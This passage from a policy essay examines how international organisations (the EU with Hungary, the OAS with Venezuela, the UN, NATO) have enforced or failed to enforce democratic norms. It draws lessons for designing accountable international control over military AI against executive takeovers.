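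There are other reasons for caution. Estonia and Hungary joined the EU on the same day and belong to many of the same organisations, so membership alone cannot explain why Hungary's democracy declined so much more. Countries may also look more democratic than they are when they apply, then relapse after joining. Meyerrose partly addresses this by controlling for the change in each country's score over the previous five years. But her method mixes comparisons between countries with changes within each one, so lasting national differences could still distort the result. *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding* considers a rival explanation, that politics changed after the Cold War and 9/11 within the powers that used to promote democracy.

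Poast and Urpelainen's finding that membership helps democracies consolidate may still hold, since they studied an earlier period and counted organisations of every kind. Meyerrose herself finds that membership is associated with more democracy when she compares all countries, including autocracies. Her mechanism is still a useful warning for anyone designing rules on military AI. If only defence ministers attend the meetings and read the inspection reports, an agreement meant to protect accountable civilian control could leave legislators knowing less than before.

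### Organisations that protect autocrats

Some organisations deliberately help rulers stay in power. Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, studied 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010. They measured how autocratic each country's fellow members were, on average, across its regional organisations. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in that measure went with a fall of about 0.3 points on a ten-point democracy scale over five years. The effect is modest, but they corrected for which countries join such bodies and compared each country with itself over time. They found no such relationship in democracies, so these organisations seem better at keeping autocrats in office than at turning democracies into autocracies.

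Cottiero and Haggard also looked at what 29 of the most authoritarian organisations do. Twenty-four have agreements on police cooperation, and 20 have sent election observers, who often approve rigged votes. Twelve have intervened militarily in a member state. Cottiero and Haggard describe these interventions as support for autocratic incumbents, but their coding counts any intervention, including peacekeeping. The list includes the African Union, which also suspends members after coups.

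Bahrain is a clearer case. In early 2011 large crowds demanded political reform from its monarchy. On 10 March the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies, promised Bahrain at least $10 billion over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Days later, Saudi-led troops from the Council's joint force entered Bahrain. Bahrain's own forces then cleared the protesters' main camp while the foreign troops guarded important sites. Several analysts whom Cottiero and Haggard cite think the intervention prevented further liberalisation. Bahrain's forces might have managed alone, but with reinforcements the king had less to fear if some of his own soldiers wavered.

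An ally could one day send a ruler a fleet of drones, or the people and software to run one, instead of troops. If his own soldiers refused to fire, he would then need neither their consent nor AI of his own. In *The Authoritarian Trojan Horse Threatening Liberal International Organizations*, Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2022) observe that backsliding states are already joining established autocracies in organisations meant to offset Western power. If one organisation suspends a leader's country, he may therefore find another that will help him.

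### How the EU dealt with Hungary

The EU had more power over Hungary than most organisations have over any member, and still took many years to use that power. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 and used large parliamentary majorities to rewrite the constitution and election rules and to weaken the courts. The European Parliament started proceedings under Article 7 of the EU treaty in September 2018. The member states could then have declared a clear risk to the EU's values by a four-fifths majority, but they held hearings for years without voting.

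Suspending Hungary's voting rights would have required unanimity among the other members. For years Hungary and Poland, which faced its own proceedings, promised to protect each other. Unanimity is hard to reach even without such a pact. If each of 26 governments independently has a 5 per cent chance of shielding the accused, they will all agree only about 26 per cent of the time (0.95²⁶).

Funding was different because a qualified majority could withhold it. In December 2022 the EU suspended €6.3 billion in regional funds for Hungary over corruption and public procurement, and it held back other money too. A year later the European Commission released about $12.1 billion after judging that Hungary had carried out enough reforms (Los Angeles Times, *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms*, 2026). It did so a day before a summit at which Orbán could have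 blocked membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

Orbán had leverage as well, since many EU decisions need every member's vote. In October 2025, when most of the €18 billion at stake was still frozen, he was threatening to block energy sanctions on Russia, Ukraine's bid for membership and a €140 billion loan to Kyiv, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія частково відмовила Угорщині у розблокуванні €545 млн* (2025). The EU's pressure had produced some reforms by then, but Orbán still held most of the power he had gathered.

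Voters removed Viktor Orbán on 12 April 2026. His opponent, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on getting Hungary's EU funds back and won enough seats to change the constitution. On 29 May, the European Commission and the new government agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion in return for reforms. Hungary had to meet 27 main targets and more than 100 others (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*). Parliament changed over 100 laws (Таралеж, *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*, 2026).

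| Part of the package | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| €10 billion for recovery from the pandemic | On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 conditions; member states still had to approve payment |
| €4.2 billion in regional funds | Member states voted in October to release it |
| About €2.2 billion in other regional funds | Still frozen over asylum, academic freedom and LGBT rights |

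The November figures come from Ion's *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR* (2026), and Deutschlandfunk's *Nach politischem Kurswechsel* (2026) reported the October vote.

We can't tell how much the frozen money contributed to Orbán's defeat, because voters were also angry about corruption and a stagnant economy. But the money gave the opposition something to promise and the new government a reason to reform quickly. This worked because Hungary still held elections that the government could lose, and Orbán left when he lost. A leader whose army would enforce the cancellation of an election could have held out against the EU much longer.

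Another limit on the EU's power to withhold money is that the 2022 mechanism lets it suspend funds only for breaches that affect its own financial interests. Corrupt procurement clearly qualifies, but the mechanism might not cover a president who put the army's AI under the sole control of his office and paid for it from the national budget.

### Venezuela and the Inter-American Charter

The Organization of American States had no comparable funds to withhold from Venezuela. On paper, its Democratic Charter does cover takeovers, because it applies both to an "interruption" of democracy and to an unconstitutional "alteration" of the constitutional order that seriously damages democracy. Any member or the secretary-general can request a meeting about an alteration, and the first response is diplomacy.

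Venezuela's opposition won control of the legislature in December 2015, and judges loyal to President Nicolás Maduro then struck down its laws. In May 2016, Luis Almagro, secretary-general of the Organization of American States, invoked the Inter-American Democratic Charter. In March 2017, Venezuela's supreme court briefly took over the legislature's powers. In June 2018, 19 governments voted for a resolution that rejected Maduro's re-election and opened the way to suspending Venezuela, but suspension needed the votes of two-thirds of the members. Support fell short partly because Venezuela had supplied several Caribbean states with cheap oil. Maduro had in any case announced in 2017 that Venezuela was leaving the organization.

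The organisation struggled to agree even on much weaker measures. After the July 2024 election, the opposition published tally sheets showing that Maduro had lost heavily. A resolution asking Venezuela to publish detailed results got 17 of the 18 votes it needed. Nobody voted against it, but 11 governments abstained and five stayed away. Venezuela's generals, who had profitable roles in mining and food distribution, declared their loyalty to Maduro, a civilian, and obeyed him.

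American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but most of his government and army stayed in place, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The United States decided on the raid alone, without the approval of the OAS or the UN Security Council. Other countries can hardly treat the raid as enforcement of a common rule if only the strongest state can decide when to apply that rule.

### American troops in American cities

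The United States helped write the Inter-American Charter, but no member of the OAS could realistically enforce it against Washington. Soldiers may not be the main danger in the United States. Rosa Brooks writes that in 2025 a small team under Elon Musk took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the US government, and could cut off officials and spending overnight. Intelligence agencies and private contractors also use armed force, and presidents have sometimes switched between them and the military to avoid reporting to Congress.

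She concludes that civilian control of the military "is no guarantee of democracy or human rights". This is persuasive, and it suggests that a rule limited to soldiers would be too narrow, because a president could put the same AI system in a police force or a border agency. The OSCE Code avoids this gap by covering police and intelligence services, but it would still not cover a team that controls only the payroll.

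When Brooks wrote in 2025, many lawsuits against the administration were undecided, including several over the use of troops at home. That June, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent about 700 Marines. He later ordered Guard troops to Washington, Portland and Chicago.

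The government relied mainly on a law that lets the president call up the Guard if there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". It argued that courts could not review his judgement that these conditions existed, or at least had to give it great weight. It said that protesters had attacked immigration officers and federal buildings, and that the troops were there to protect them. It also argued that this protection did not breach the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the army from enforcing civilian law.

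California, Oregon and Illinois replied that their police could handle the protests. They accused Trump of exaggerating the violence, taking over forces that normally answer to governors, and using soldiers as police. The courts gave different answers in different cities:

- **Los Angeles:** In June 2025 an appeals court held that judges could review the president's decision, but only with great deference, and let him keep the troops there. In September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that soldiers had broken the Posse Comitatus Act through crowd control and traffic blockades. The appeals court put that ruling on hold. In December Breyer ordered the government to return the Guard to the governor.
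- **Portland:** Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the deployment in October. She called his reasons "simply untethered to the facts". When the government then tried to use Guard troops from other states, she blocked those too.
- **Chicago:** On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to allow the deployment while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the military. If so, the president could call up the Guard under this law only where he could lawfully use the military to enforce the law, and the government had not shown that he could do so in Illinois.
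- **Washington:** A judge ruled the deployment unlawful in November, but an appeals court let it continue the next month. The president has more power there because the capital is not a state.

On 31 December Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago. Two weeks later he threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Minneapolis. That law gives the president broader power to use the military at home, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on it.

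The deployments were not an executive takeover, and courts stopped several of them. But in Los Angeles, the December order came six months after the first troops arrived. Judges could also rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their rulings, whereas machines would do so only if somebody had given court orders priority over the president's instructions.

No international organisation played a significant part, although the United States had accepted the OSCE Code. The Code requires a state that uses its armed forces for internal security to follow constitutional procedures, keep the forces subject to the rule of law and use only as much force as enforcement requires. Other governments could have asked the United States for an explanation, but they could not have made it withdraw any troops.

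### Rules that leading states can escape

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such decisions. The UN can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, so any of the five could veto its own expulsion. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five would have to ratify.

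Permanent members of the UN Security Council can also use their veto to block enforcement of a court's judgment. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

NATO's founding treaty mentions democracy but has no expulsion clause. A member can leave after a year's notice. General treaty law might allow the other members to end the treaty with a state that had seriously violated it, but they would have to act unanimously and agree that undemocratic rule was such a violation. Expelling the United States would also remove most of the alliance's military strength.

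The Council of Europe, which has no permanent members with vetoes, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. But the European Court of Human Rights lost its authority over anything Russia did after that September. The expulsion therefore punished the government partly by ending a protection for its citizens, who could no longer take new abuses to the court.

Leading military powers can also decline to join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and out of the International Criminal Court. Their allies sometimes write exceptions for them. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, lets members take part in military operations with states that still use these weapons. States that do join may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states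 decided to quit the mine ban because of Russia.

A treaty on accountable control of military AI could have the same problem. The countries with the most capable systems would give up the most by joining and have the least need for other countries' approval. If they stayed out, the treaty could still protect people in smaller countries, but those countries would have to accept checks that their most powerful neighbours refuse.

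### An international body needs control too

An international body that could disable a member's military AI might stop a president from using drones against parliament, but whoever controlled the body could also disarm an elected government. The people who held its codes would be obvious targets for spies and plotters, and voters in most member countries would hardly know who these people were.

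Voting rules can reduce the danger only by making legitimate action harder. Imagine a body with nine member governments, each of which independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the body's power. The table shows how often those that want to misuse it would have enough votes to do so, and how often they would have enough to block its proper use.

| Votes needed to act | Chance they could misuse the power | Chance they could block its proper use |
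|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| All 9 | Almost zero | 87% |

Real governments do not turn abusive independently of one another, so two-thirds may be a less reasonable compromise than it looks. If democracy declines across a whole region at once, the chance of misuse could be much higher than the figure in the table. The organisations that Cottiero and Haggard studied are extreme cases, in which most members share an interest in protecting rulers.

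In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with an international army. A shared executive would have run the army, and a parliamentary assembly could have dismissed that executive by a two-thirds vote. The French parliament rejected the plan in 1954, so nobody learned whether the assembly would have had enough information to use its power well.

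National parliaments can keep some control. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government normally needs parliament's consent before it sends armed forces into operations, including NATO and UN missions. Parliaments could similarly insist on approving in advance the exact circumstances in which an outside body may disable their country's systems. They couldn't vote on each shutdown, because it might have to happen within minutes, but they could make the outside body's power expire unless they renewed it.

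A government would also need a way to challenge a mistake. When the UN Security Council first ordered states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, those people had no independent body to appeal to. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure against one of them, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, because he had had no fair chance to defend himself. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the sanctions list. An army whose air defences had been switched off by mistake could not wait a year, so a body with the power to switch them off would need judges on call and a quick way to switch them back on.

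Giving the body less power would be safer. Inspectors who can only report what they find cannot disarm anyone, even if they are wrong or corrupt. A body that can withhold future software updates could do more harm, but a government would usually have time to object. Giving the body more of the power it would need to stop a takeover within minutes also makes it more useful to someone planning one.
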